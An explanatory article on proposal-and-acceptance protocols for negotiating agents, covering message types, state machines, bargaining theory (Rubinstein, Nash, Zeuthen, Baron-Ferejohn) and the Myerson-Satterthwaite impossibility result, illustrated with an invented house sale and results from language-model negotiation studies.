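# Proposal-and-acceptance protocols in agent dialogue

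## What a proposal-and-acceptance protocol is

A proposal-and-acceptance protocol is a set of rules for reaching agreements between agents, which may be people, companies or software acting for either. A deal must start as an explicit proposal, and it takes effect only when the other side explicitly accepts. Contract law treats many agreements this way. Computer scientists adopted the same pattern for programs that bargain, and some designers now apply it to language models.

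A house is for sale at $240,000. The seller will not go below $225,000, the buyer will not go above $235,000, and neither knows the other's limit. In *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) had several hundred people negotiate a sale with these limits, once by exchanging only numbers and once by talking. The two versions below are invented and simpler.

In the first version, the two sides write to each other freely. The buyer writes that they like the house and could pay $230,000 for a handover in June. The seller replies with a paragraph about the fireplaces. The buyer mentions the $230,000 again. The seller writes that this works if the handover can wait until August. The buyer answers that it sounds good and that they should sort out the details, and both log off. They may have agreed on $230,000 and an August handover, on the price but not the date, or on nothing.

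In the second version, every message has a declared type: propose, accept, reject or plain text. The buyer proposes a price of $230,000 and a handover on June 30. While the proposal stands, the seller can only accept or reject it. The seller wants the later date but cannot attach it to an acceptance, so the seller rejects the proposal and sends a new one for $228,000 with a handover on August 31. The buyer accepts. The software records a sale on those terms and closes the session.

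The typed sale does not allow the paragraph about fireplaces, because a standing proposal must be answered first. A protocol cannot force an agent to reply, but it can define what silence means. In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer calls out falling prices, and Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) note in *Automated Negotiation* that the auctioneer can infer from silence alone that nobody accepts. In the house sale, if a proposal is still unanswered at the deadline, the seller keeps the house.

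Typed messages also rule out the answer "Yes, if". The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, published by UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute for private law, treat an acceptance that changes the terms as a rejection and a counteroffer. But if the changes do not materially alter the offer, the reply is an acceptance, and the changes enter the contract unless the offeror objects without undue delay. Somebody therefore has to judge whether two more months in the house are material. With typed messages, the parties don't have to make that judgement, but they need an extra message or two.

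Researchers who study negotiation can also struggle to tell whether a deal exists. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had language models bargain in unstructured chat, and their software at first misread how some conversations had ended. After an audit, the agreement rate in chat for one of the two models was about 97%, compared with 100% with structured messages. The first count had suggested a much larger gap.

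### Five rules that usually come together

The typed sale differs from the chat in five ways, and each could change the outcome without the others.

Declared message types mainly help whoever reads the messages, since a program can find the proposals without interpreting prose. By themselves, they forbid very little. In an example from FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which wrote standards for agent software, one agent accepts an offer to stream a film "when the customer is ready". The message is typed as an acceptance even though it is conditional. Types alone should make deals easier to count but may have little effect on the deals themselves.

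A protocol can change what proposals contain by requiring them to be formal and complete. *A Practical System Architecture for Contract Automation* (Palm, Bodin and Schelén, 2024) describes a system in which each proposed contract is a filled-in legal template, valid only if every blank (buyer, quantity, price and so on) has a value of the right kind. The two parties are then very unlikely to understand the deal differently. However, they can't settle the price today and the date next week, and a complete proposal for a deal with many parts takes some work to write.

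The forced response, under which the receiver of a formal proposal may only accept or reject it, removes stalling but can also remove useful information. Jennings and colleagues argued that an agent who receives only a yes or no cannot tell why a proposal failed, how close the two sides are or what to change next, so it keeps guessing until a proposal happens to be acceptable. They suggested letting the receiver answer with a critique (the price is fine, but the date is too late) or a counterproposal. A bare accept-or-reject rule may therefore slow the whole negotiation even though each step is quick, especially when a deal has many terms. This problem should shrink if the agents may exchange free text between proposals, meaning natural-language messages that commit nobody and change no payoff by themselves. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

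Turn order and the deadline affect who gets the gain. If the buyer proposes $226,000 when there is time for only one answer, the seller can either accept $1,000 more than their minimum or get nothing. Bargaining theory also gives conditions under which the first proposer has an advantage. Designers measure the deadline in rounds or in clock time, as *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) explains, and the choice matters when one agent thinks faster than the other.

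Acceptance is binding when the system enforces it. Binding acceptance is easy to confuse with the forced response, but some real systems have one without the other. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025) describes WS-Agreement Negotiation, a specification for agreements between providers and consumers of computing services. The receiver of a completely specified offer must accept or reject it, but an offer in the "acceptable" state binds nobody. In *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016), Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues imagine a product fair where agents on visitors' phones bargain with agents at the booths. The deals they find are recommendations, and the humans may renegotiate when they meet. An agent in such a system risks little by accepting carelessly, so agreements should be more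 frequent but each worth less.

When acceptance is binding, one party has to bear the cost of a mistaken acceptance. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, addresses this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states may adopt. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article limits this rule when the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

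Few experiments vary these rules one at a time. In Heddaya and colleagues' numbers-only version, people could only accept or counter, could not use language, and typed instead of speaking as they did in the other version. Any of these changes could explain a difference in results.

### The protocol as a state machine

Jennings and colleagues describe a protocol by its states, the events that change the state, and the actions each participant may take in each state. Four states are enough for the typed sale.

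| State | Who may move | Legal moves and where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent whose turn it is | Plain text (stays open); propose (to proposal pending); leave (to ended) |
| Proposal pending | Only the receiver of the proposal | Accept (to agreed); reject (back to open) |
| Agreed | Nobody | None; the terms of the accepted proposal apply |
| Ended | Nobody | None; each side has what it would have without a deal |

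If the deadline passes in either of the first two states, the session moves to the ended state. In a looser version, the receiver can also make a counteroffer, which replaces the old proposal, and the two agents swap roles.

A dialogue reaches "agreed" only when the side that received a proposal accepts it. An agent therefore cannot accept its own proposal, or accept before there is one. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the second restriction into a price-bargaining test for language models, where the accept move is unavailable until the other side has made an offer. Real networks need another safeguard because an acceptance and a counteroffer can cross in transit. Palm and colleagues require each acceptance or rejection to refer to one particular offer, and they allow at most one accepted offer per session.

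The table has no move for withdrawing a proposal. UNIDROIT lets an offeror revoke an ordinary offer until the other side has sent its acceptance. A designer who wants the same rule has to add a move from "proposal pending" back to "open" and decide what happens if the withdrawal and the acceptance cross in transit.

### Three meanings of "reject"

In the table, a rejection clears the proposal and the conversation resumes. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) uses this meaning in its planning dialogues. In other protocols, "rejection" means something harsher or more demanding.

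In the Propose protocol of FIPA (2001), one agent proposes to do something and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Either reply ends the exchange, so talks continue after a rejection only if somebody starts a new exchange.

A protocol may also require a rejection to include either a counterproposal or a reason, as in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*. Alternating offers, a protocol in which two sides take turns making proposals, has no separate reject message. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) lists its moves as proposing, accepting the previous proposal, and terminating, so an agent that dislikes an offer must propose other terms or leave. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) calls this protocol standard for negotiations between two parties.

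The seller who faces $230,000 and a June handover should behave differently depending on what follows a rejection. If a rejection ends the talks, the seller gives up $5,000 over their minimum by rejecting, and a seller who cares only about money would accept anything above $225,000. The August deal never comes up. If a rejection clears the proposal, the seller loses only time and can explain about the date. If the seller has to counter, they can offer a lower price with a later handover, but the buyer must infer from those terms that the date matters. Two experiments with a "forced accept-or-reject rule" may therefore have put very different pressure on the agents.

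### Protocol and strategy

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a protocol to the rules for moving pieces in chess, and a strategy to how a player chooses the next move. According to Zhang and colleagues, the protocol fixes the order of moves, the available actions, what information is revealed, and when the negotiation ends. The strategy covers the rest, such as what to propose, how fast to concede, and when to give up. For example, the protocol allows the seller to reject $230,000, but the seller's strategy determines whether to do so.

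The designer partly chooses where the protocol ends and strategy begins. Zhang and colleagues also require that concessions go one way, so a buyer who has offered $228,000 cannot return to $226,000. This makes a rule of what is only a tactic in most house sales. At the extreme, a protocol can remove the need for strategy. Jennings and colleagues mention auctions in which each bidder does best to bid up to their true value whatever the others do, which economists call strategy-proof. Bargaining by proposals is not strategy-proof, because a buyer who opens with a truthful $235,000 gives away the whole gain.

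The distinction also affects how one should design tests. Zhang and colleagues want to compare agents, so they hold the protocol and the other side's behaviour fixed. Comparing protocols requires running the same agents under different rules, and even then the agents may change their strategies when the rules change.

### Measuring the result

A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. Here it is $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer. At a price *p*, the buyer gains $235,000 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − $225,000. The two gains always add up to $10,000, which is the surplus, or the total gain from making the deal.

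A deal is individually rational if it leaves no party worse off than no deal, which in this sale means any price from $225,000 to $235,000. The right to reject any offer does not guarantee such a deal in practice, because an agent may still accept a bad offer. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models playing customers and suppliers reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and 15.1% of the time they accepted deals that made them worse off.

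Efficiency is the share of the largest possible surplus that the parties realise. If they negotiate only the price, any individually rational deal scores 100% and a failure scores zero. If they also negotiate the handover date, a deal can score somewhere in between. Suppose staying until August is worth $4,000 to the seller and costs the buyer $1,000. The largest possible surplus is then $13,000, and a June sale realises $10,000 of it, or 77%. The deal in the typed sale, $228,000 with an August handover, gives the buyer $6,000 and the seller $7,000. Both gain more than the $5,000 each would get from a June sale at $230,000.

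Albayaydh and Zhao write the efficiency of an outcome *o* as a ratio, with *o*\* for the best possible outcome and *vᵢ* for the value to agent *i*:

Eff(*o*) = Σ *vᵢ*(*o*) / Σ *vᵢ*(*o*\*)

This equals the share of surplus only if everyone's payoff is zero when there is no deal. If payoffs instead included the value of the house, which is worth $225,000 to a seller who keeps it and $235,000 to the buyer, a failed sale would score almost 96% in the version with only a price. It is safer to measure gains over no deal.

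A protocol can be judged on four outcomes: agreement rate, efficiency, division and delay. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. A high rate is good only where a worthwhile deal exists. If the most the buyer will pay is less than the least the seller will accept, the right result is no sale. Zhang and colleagues score such cases separately.

Division is how the parties split the surplus. At $228,000 in June, the buyer gets 70% of it. Agreement and division can conflict, because a tough bargainer gets more from each deal but loses some deals. A buyer who closes nine sales in ten and gets 60% of the surplus in each averages 54%, slightly more than the 50% for a buyer who always closes and splits evenly.

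Delay is the number of rounds or the time before the deal, and it can outweigh a good result on the other measures. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply contracts, language models realised 95.4% of the possible surplus before a deduction for lost time and 66.2% after it. They needed about three rounds on average, while the theoretical benchmark took 1.25 and kept 96.4% of the surplus.

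## Bargaining theory when the only moves are offers and answers

Suppose now that the buyer and the seller of the house know each other's limits. Both can see that a sale creates a surplus of $10,000, so they only have to settle how to split it. If each side cares only about money and can do nothing except make offers and answer them, we can often work out the split from the protocol alone.

### Counting back from the last offer

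The simplest protocol, which economists call the ultimatum game, allows a single offer. The buyer names a price, the seller accepts or rejects it, and a rejection ends the talks. The seller gets nothing by rejecting, so any price above $225,000 is better, and the buyer can offer $225,000 and one cent. At exactly $225,000 the seller is indifferent, and theorists usually assume that an indifferent party accepts. The buyer keeps essentially the whole surplus, a share of 1.

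If the seller may instead reject the offer and make one counteroffer, the same reasoning applies to the counteroffer, and the seller takes everything. Payne (2013) points out in *Bargaining / Negotiation*, a set of lecture slides, that with any fixed number of rounds, whoever makes the last offer has all the power.

This extreme result assumes that the parties lose nothing by waiting. Theorists usually represent the loss from waiting with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a gain for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of $1,000 in the next round is worth $900 now. A more patient party has a factor closer to 1.

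Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and the buyer goes first. With two rounds, the seller could reject the first offer and take the whole surplus in the second round, which is worth 0.90 now. The buyer therefore has to offer the seller 0.90 and keeps 0.10. With three rounds, the buyer makes the last offer and would take everything, so in round two the seller would have to offer the buyer 0.90, keeping 0.10. That 0.10 is worth only 0.09 in round one, so the buyer offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

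The same step applies to each further round. The buyer's share is 1 minus 0.9 times the share a first proposer would get with one fewer round.

| Rounds allowed | Who would make the last offer | Buyer's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | 1.00 | $225,000 |
| 2 | Seller | 0.10 | $234,000 |
| 3 | Buyer | 0.91 | $225,900 |
| 4 | Seller | 0.18 | $233,190 |
| 5 | Buyer | 0.84 | $226,629 |
| 10 | Seller | 0.34 | $231,572 |
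| 11 | Buyer | 0.69 | $228,085 |

In every row the seller accepts the first offer, so nobody uses the later rounds. Yet adding an eleventh round doubles the buyer's share. These swings shrink slowly as the limit rises, and the buyer still gets 0.46 with 20 rounds and 0.58 with 21. A designer who picks a round limit for technical reasons may therefore be deciding who gets most of the money. With a deadline in clock time, the advantage goes to whoever makes the last offer that the other side still has time to answer.

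### Bargaining without a last round

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) removed the deadline. The two sides alternate offers for as long as they like, and only impatience pushes them to agree. According to Mohammad's *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, designing strategies for this protocol and its extensions is still one of the two dominant lines of research on automated negotiation.

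Without a last round, the players have no endpoint from which to reason backward, and Nash equilibrium alone does not narrow down the split. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side gains by changing only its own. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows that every split of the surplus can result from a Nash equilibrium of this game. For example, both sides might always propose $8,000 for the seller and $2,000 for the buyer, and refuse anything less than their own share. Neither can do better given the other's strategy.

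But the seller's threat to refuse is not credible. If the buyer offers $7,900, the seller can take it or wait for $8,000 in the next round, which is worth $7,200 now, so rejecting the offer loses $700. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is its best choice at every point of the talks, including points that the talks would never reach. Only one split in Rubinstein's game meets this requirement.

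To find it, let *x* be the share that the buyer keeps when the buyer proposes, and *y* the share that the seller keeps when the seller proposes. Their discount factors are *d*₁ for the buyer and *d*₂ for the seller. A proposer has to give the other side exactly what waiting one round is worth to it:

*x* = 1 − *d*₂*y*

*y* = 1 − *d*₁*x*

Putting the second line into the first gives

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

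These two lines assume that the same shares recur whenever the same side proposes. Ray's proof does not need that assumption. In the proof, *m* is the worst share the buyer could get as proposer in any equilibrium, and *M* is the best the seller could get as proposer. The buyer can always secure at least 1 − *d*₂*M*, since the seller can expect no more than *M* from the next round. The seller can get at most 1 − *d*₁*m*, since the buyer will not accept less than *d*₁*m*. Together, these bounds show that the buyer's worst share is at least the value given by the formula. The same argument with best and worst exchanged shows that the buyer's best share is at most that value, so the buyer's equilibrium share as proposer is unique.

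If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 0.526, of the surplus. If the buyer proposes first with a factor of 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4, the buyer gets 0.6 / 0.64, or 0.94, and pays $225,625. Patience matters far more than the first move in this example, since going first raises the impatient seller's share only from 0.06 to 0.16.

Agreement is immediate because delay destroys value that the proposer could keep. With both discount factors at 0.9, a seller who waits gets 0.526 in the next round, which is worth 0.474 now, and the buyer gets 0.474, which is worth 0.426 now. These present values add up to only 0.9, so waiting would destroy 0.1. If the buyer offers the seller 0.474 immediately, the seller is no worse off and the buyer keeps 0.526, which is the 0.426 from waiting plus the 0.1 that delay would have destroyed.

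This prediction is often wrong. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2011), in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, mention strikes in labour negotiations and protracted haggling over prices, and the language models in the supply-contract study also took longer than their benchmark. Economists hoped to explain such delays by private information, meaning that one side does not know what a deal is worth to the other.

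Faster rounds shrink the advantage of going first. For two equally patient parties, the proposer gets 1 / (1 + *d*), which approaches one half as rounds get shorter and *d* approaches 1. With a factor of 0.99, the proposer gets 0.503. A difference in patience still affects the split. If the factors of 0.9 and 0.4 apply to a whole day and software agents exchange an offer every second, the more patient side gets about 0.90 whoever starts.

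The form of the waiting cost can matter more than its size. Rubinstein also considered parties who lose a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction of their gain. If a round costs the buyer $200 and the seller $300, a buyer who goes first gets the entire $10,000. If the costs are swapped, the same buyer gets only $200, because that is what the seller would lose by rejecting the offer and taking everything in the next round. A small difference in running costs, such as fees per message, could therefore in theory decide how the whole sum is divided.

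A typed protocol may also restrict which prices an agent can name. An exercise in Maßberg's *Mathematics of Games* (2013) requires shares to be whole hundredths and both discount factors to exceed 0.99. Any split can then be an equilibrium again. For the seller who insists on $8,000, the next lower offer is now $7,900, and waiting a round for $8,000 costs less than $80, so rejecting $7,900 is the better choice and the threat is credible. If agents exchange offers very quickly but can change prices only in large steps, Rubinstein's formula no longer determines who gets what.

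### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash analysed bargaining in 1950 without specifying a protocol. He asked which deal would be reasonable, given only what each possible deal, or no deal, would be worth to each party. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal.

With the August handover from earlier, the house sale creates a total gain of $13,000. The product of the two sides' gains is largest when each side gains $6,500, which happens at a price of $227,500. The price in the invented sale was $228,000, only $500 higher.

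Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no deal that would be better for one party and no worse for the other. It treats parties in identical positions identically. The chosen deal does not change if one party measures its gains in different units, or if deals that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable. The last condition is the most contested, because it makes a party's best conceivable deal irrelevant to what that party gets.

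Rubinstein's protocol leads to nearly the same deal as Nash's solution, even though neither side is trying to be reasonable. Suppose both sides are equally patient, with a discount factor of *d* per round, and call the buyer's equilibrium proposal B and the seller's S. The seller's gain under B is *d* times the seller's gain under S, and the buyer's gain under S is *d* times the buyer's gain under B. Both proposals therefore have the same product of gains, the quantity that Nash's solution maximises. If *d* is 0.9 and the total gain is 1, this product is 0.526 × 0.474, or 0.249, and the maximum is 0.25. As rounds get faster, the two proposals converge on the maximum from opposite sides. If one side is more patient, they converge on a weighted version of Nash's solution that favours that side.

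A designer could also skip the bargaining. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes a one-step protocol in which each agent submits one proposal and the system adopts the one with the larger product of gains, or flips a coin if they tie. An agent's best strategy is to submit the deal it likes most among those with the largest product. The result is efficient, meaning that no other deal would be better for one side without harming the other, and no agent gains by deviating. In his lecture slides, *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006), Endriss nevertheless asks why anyone should accept such a protocol. The division is built into the rules, so two companies that disagree about what is fair would probably argue about the protocol itself. The system also has to know what each deal is worth to each side.

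### Conceding step by step

People often start with demands that favor themselves and then make concessions. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) based a protocol for software agents on this habit. Their example is two postmen who can exchange letters before their rounds so that both walk less.

In each round of the monotonic concession protocol, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, each agent must either repeat its last proposal or replace it with one that is better for the other agent. If an agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other is asking for, they have a deal. If both agents repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks end without a deal. There is no accept message, because the system can detect agreement by comparing the proposals.

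With a finite number of possible deals, the talks have to end, although Payne notes that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of tasks to share. An agent can easily check that the other has conceded by looking only at its own gain. But to make a concession, it has to know what the other side would prefer.

The protocol does not settle who should concede. Zlotkin and Rosenschein took a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who had proposed it in 1930. Each agent compares what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks failed:

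Risk = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal

An agent with a high value would lose little more from conflict than from giving in, so it can stand firm. The agent with the lower value concedes just enough that the other agent's value becomes the lower one.

Suppose there are five sensible ways to share the letters, and that they save postmen A and B (12, 1), (10, 3), (7, 5), (4, 6) or (1, 7) kilometres. These numbers are invented. If both use Zeuthen's rule, the talks run like this:

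| Round | A proposes | B proposes | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 1) | (1, 7) | 0.92 | 0.86 | B |
| 2 | (12, 1) | (4, 6) | 0.67 | 0.83 | A |
| 3 | (10, 3) | (4, 6) | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| 4 | (10, 3) | (7, 5) | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |
| 5 | (7, 5) | (7, 5) | – | – | Agreement |

They agree on (7, 5), which has the largest product of gains, 35. If we rearrange the two risk formulas, we see that the agent with the lower risk value always has the current proposal with the smaller product. Each concession therefore replaces the worse of the two proposals by Nash's measure, until no better one is left. The economist John Harsanyi had proved in the 1950s that Zeuthen's rule leads to Nash's solution.

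However, the Nash solution need not maximise the total saving. The deal (10, 3) would save 13 kilometres, while the agreed deal saves 12, an efficiency of 92%. If A could pay B, they could choose (10, 3) and share the benefit of the extra kilometre, but these postmen can trade only letters.

Zeuthen's rule also gives agents a reason to break it at the last step. Suppose A proposes (3, 2) and B proposes (2, 3). Their risks are equal, so both should concede. They then swap proposals and flip a coin, for an average of 2.5 each. But one concession is enough for a deal, so if A expects B to concede, A can get 3 by refusing to. B can reason the same way, and if both refuse, both get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose that each agent concede with a certain probability, which is 80% here. Neither then gains by deviating, but 4% of such talks fail and the average falls to 2.4.

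The economist Rasmusen starts from a similar idea, that the side with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. If a breakdown only delays the deal, his model leads to an exactly equal split after some delay. So bargainers need not agree immediately, even when payoffs are known.

### Three parties and a vote

With three parties, the protocol must also specify how many of them have to accept. In the model in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989), a randomly drawn member proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and all members vote on the proposal immediately. If it fails, the next round begins with a new random draw. The requirement to vote immediately, which political scientists call a closed rule, is a forced response for a group.

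Suppose members behave the same way in every round, whatever happened before. They are in identical positions before each draw, so each expects a third of the sum on average. Waiting for the next round is therefore worth *d*/3 to each of them, and anyone offered at least that much votes yes.

Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote, so the proposer pays one member *d*/3, gives the third member nothing and keeps 1 − *d*/3. Under unanimity, the proposer has to pay both of the others *d*/3 and keeps 1 − 2*d*/3. When members are very patient, these shares are about two thirds and one third, so requiring one more acceptance halves the proposer's share. In a larger group, the proposer has to buy more votes but still keeps at least half under majority rule.

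The shares also depend on who proposes after a rejection. Ray compares the random draw with a rule that lets the first member to reject make the next proposal. Under unanimity with three members and a discount factor of 0.9, each responder gets 0.30 with the random draw and 0.32 when the rejector proposes, because rejecting now brings the right to make an offer. In *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative*, a member whose proposal has failed cannot propose again until the others have had their turn. This lowers the proposer's share under majority rule, even when everybody is fully patient, because members who vote no have a better chance of proposing next and so must be offered more to vote yes.

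Baron and Ferejohn also studied an open rule, under which another member may amend a proposal before the vote. This resembles the looser kind of forced response, which allows counteroffers. The proposer may have to satisfy more members to keep them from amending the proposal, and agreement can take several rounds.

*Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?* (Eraslan and Merlo, 2017) shows that unanimity can produce more unequal results than majority rule when the surplus depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose a deal is worth 100 if Ann proposes it and 90 if Bob or Carol does, with a discount factor of 0.99. Under unanimity, waiting for her own turn is worth about 97 to Ann, so Bob and Carol can never offer her enough. Since only Ann's proposals can pass, Bob and Carol gain nothing by waiting, and she can keep all 100. Under majority rule, Bob and Carol could make a deal without her.

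Results for three or more parties also depend heavily on the assumption that members ignore the past. Ray shows that without it, many other divisions are possible, even under unanimity. Suppose the three members expect a certain division and the proposer demands more. At least one of the others will then be offered half the sum or less. She rejects, because everyone will then expect her to take the whole sum in the next round, which is worth more than half to her if her discount factor is above 0.5, and the proposer ends up with nothing. This punishment fails with two parties, because the proposer may offer the only responder nearly everything. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), a set of online notes on Baron and Ferejohn's article, gives a similar condition for majority rule. With five members, any division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is above 0.875.

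### What the results depend on

All these calculations require agents to know each other's payoffs. The buyer who offers the seller exactly what waiting is worth to the seller has to know that value, and Zeuthen's rule requires each agent to compute the other's risk. Agents may have good reason to hide such information. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, a postman who conceals a letter saves an average of 6 units of walking instead of 4.

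A proposer who does not know what the others will accept may also offer more. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) models this for three parties under majority rule. Suppose the proposer thinks that the smallest share a member will accept is equally likely to be anywhere between nothing and the whole sum, and expects to get 20% if the proposal fails. The best offer to a single partner is then 40%, above the third that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts for patient members. If the proposer expects nothing after a failure, offering one partner half brings in 25% of the sum on average, and offering everyone a third brings in 18.5%. The equal split leaves the proposer a smaller share but is more likely to pass, because it needs only one of the other two members to accept.

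Rejections have to be credible as well. The theory assumes that a party rejects an offer only when it expects to gain from rejecting, but people in ultimatum experiments often turn down low offers even though they lose money. A proposer who expects this should offer more than a cent. What the parties can do to each other between offers also affects which threats are credible. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) describes parties who play a separate game in every round without agreement, as a union and a company might during a dispute. With full information, this model can have several equilibria, some with delayed agreement.

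The deal has to be binding, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) assume that someone outside the negotiation can enforce it. If the seller could reopen the price after accepting $225,900, the three-round calculation would no longer apply, because bargaining could continue after the buyer's last offer.

These models leave out any talk besides offers and answers. If payoffs are known and there is only one equilibrium, a seller who writes "I won't go below $230,000" gives the buyer no reason to change the offer. But when there are several equilibria, as with coarse price steps or three patient parties, non-binding talk could help the parties settle on one.

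## What private information rules out and what free talk can add

In the original house sale, neither side knows the other's limit. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such situations. The designer expects agents to keep their values private and pursue their own interests, and tries to choose rules that lead to good results anyway.

Suppose the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere from $220,000 to $240,000. Both sides know these odds, but each knows only its own limit. A sale would be worthwhile in half of all cases. The possible gain averages $3,333 across all cases, including those where no sale is worthwhile.

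### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, any outcome that agents achieve in an equilibrium of some protocol is one they could also achieve by reporting their values in confidence to a coordinator, under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. This holds whether the protocol uses sealed bids, twenty rounds of offers, or an hour of conversation followed by a formal proposal, so a designer doesn't need to check every protocol separately.

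*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains why a coordinator can reproduce a protocol's equilibrium outcome with both sides reporting their values honestly. The coordinator asks each side for its value, works out what somebody with that value would have done under the original protocol, and carries out the result. If the buyer could gain by lying to the coordinator, the buyer could also have gained under the original protocol by acting like somebody with a different value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

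The argument works for any kind of message. If a paragraph about fireplaces would affect the price, the coordinator can work out that effect too. So if no honest-reporting protocol can reach a certain result, neither chat nor a set of typed messages can reach it. The argument also covers delay, because if both sides discount at the same rate, a delayed sale is worth as much to them as an immediate sale that happens only with some probability.

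The principle sets a limit on what protocols can achieve, but real parties may fall short of it because somebody has to run the calculation honestly. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) point out in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that if a seller ran it herself and nobody could check her costs, she would always claim the cost that allows the highest price.

### Why some worthwhile sales must fail

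Myerson and Satterthwaite used the principle to prove that private information makes some waste unavoidable when one seller and one buyer bargain over one object. Under the theorem's assumptions, no protocol has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The assumptions are that the two values are independent, that each can lie anywhere in its own interval, and that the intervals overlap. Both sides must also care only about their expected gain in money, and neither side, knowing its own value, can expect to lose by taking part. No outsider puts money in.

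To see why, suppose some protocol did produce every worthwhile house sale. A buyer with a limit of $234,000 would then buy from 70% of sellers. A buyer with a limit of $235,000 could imitate that buyer, make the same purchases at the same prices, and gain $1,000 more from each. For honesty to be worthwhile, the protocol must therefore leave the second buyer at least $700 better off on average than the first.

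Adding up such steps from the bottom of the range shows that the average buyer has to gain $3,333. The same reasoning applies to sellers, so the two sides together need $6,667. The sales create only $3,333 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the other half.

The result depends on the values being able to fall anywhere in an interval. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, because trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. Even a small chance of values in between makes full efficiency impossible again. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) instead dropped the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has, and found cases in which fully efficient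 trade is possible.

### How much sealed bids can achieve

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a simple protocol for this problem. The buyer and seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

Neither side should submit its true limit. If the seller raises her ask by a dollar, she gets 50 cents more from every sale that still happens, but she loses the buyers who would have bid just enough to meet the old ask. Let 0 stand for the bottom of the range of values and 1 for the top. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, bids go up to 3/4 and are evenly spread. A seller with cost *c* who asks *a* therefore balances half of (3/4 − *a*) against (*a* − *c*). The same calculation for a buyer with value *v*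 gives the second of these two strategies:

Ask = (2/3)*c* + 1/4

Bid = (2/3)*v* + 1/12

The seller with a minimum of $225,000 asks $228,333, the buyer with a limit of $235,000 bids $231,667, and they trade at $230,000. In general, the bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, which is $5,000 in the house sale, so pairs with a smaller positive gap miss a deal that would benefit both sides.

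Let *g* be the gap *v* − *c*. With uniform values, a positive gap of size *g* has density 1 − *g*, so the average gain is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) over the gaps that lead to trade. From 0 to 1, the integral is 1/6, the largest possible gain. From 1/4 to 1, it is 9/64. The efficiency is 9/64 divided by 1/6, or about 84%, so about 16% of the possible gain is lost.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary protocol without a subsidy does better than this when values are uniform. Some simpler protocols do worse:

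| Protocol | When a sale happens | Worthwhile sales made | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, equilibrium above | The gap is at least $5,000 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of $230,000 | The price suits both sides | 50% | 75% |
| Seller names one price | The price suits the buyer | 50% | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | The gap is at least $10,000 | 25% | 50% |

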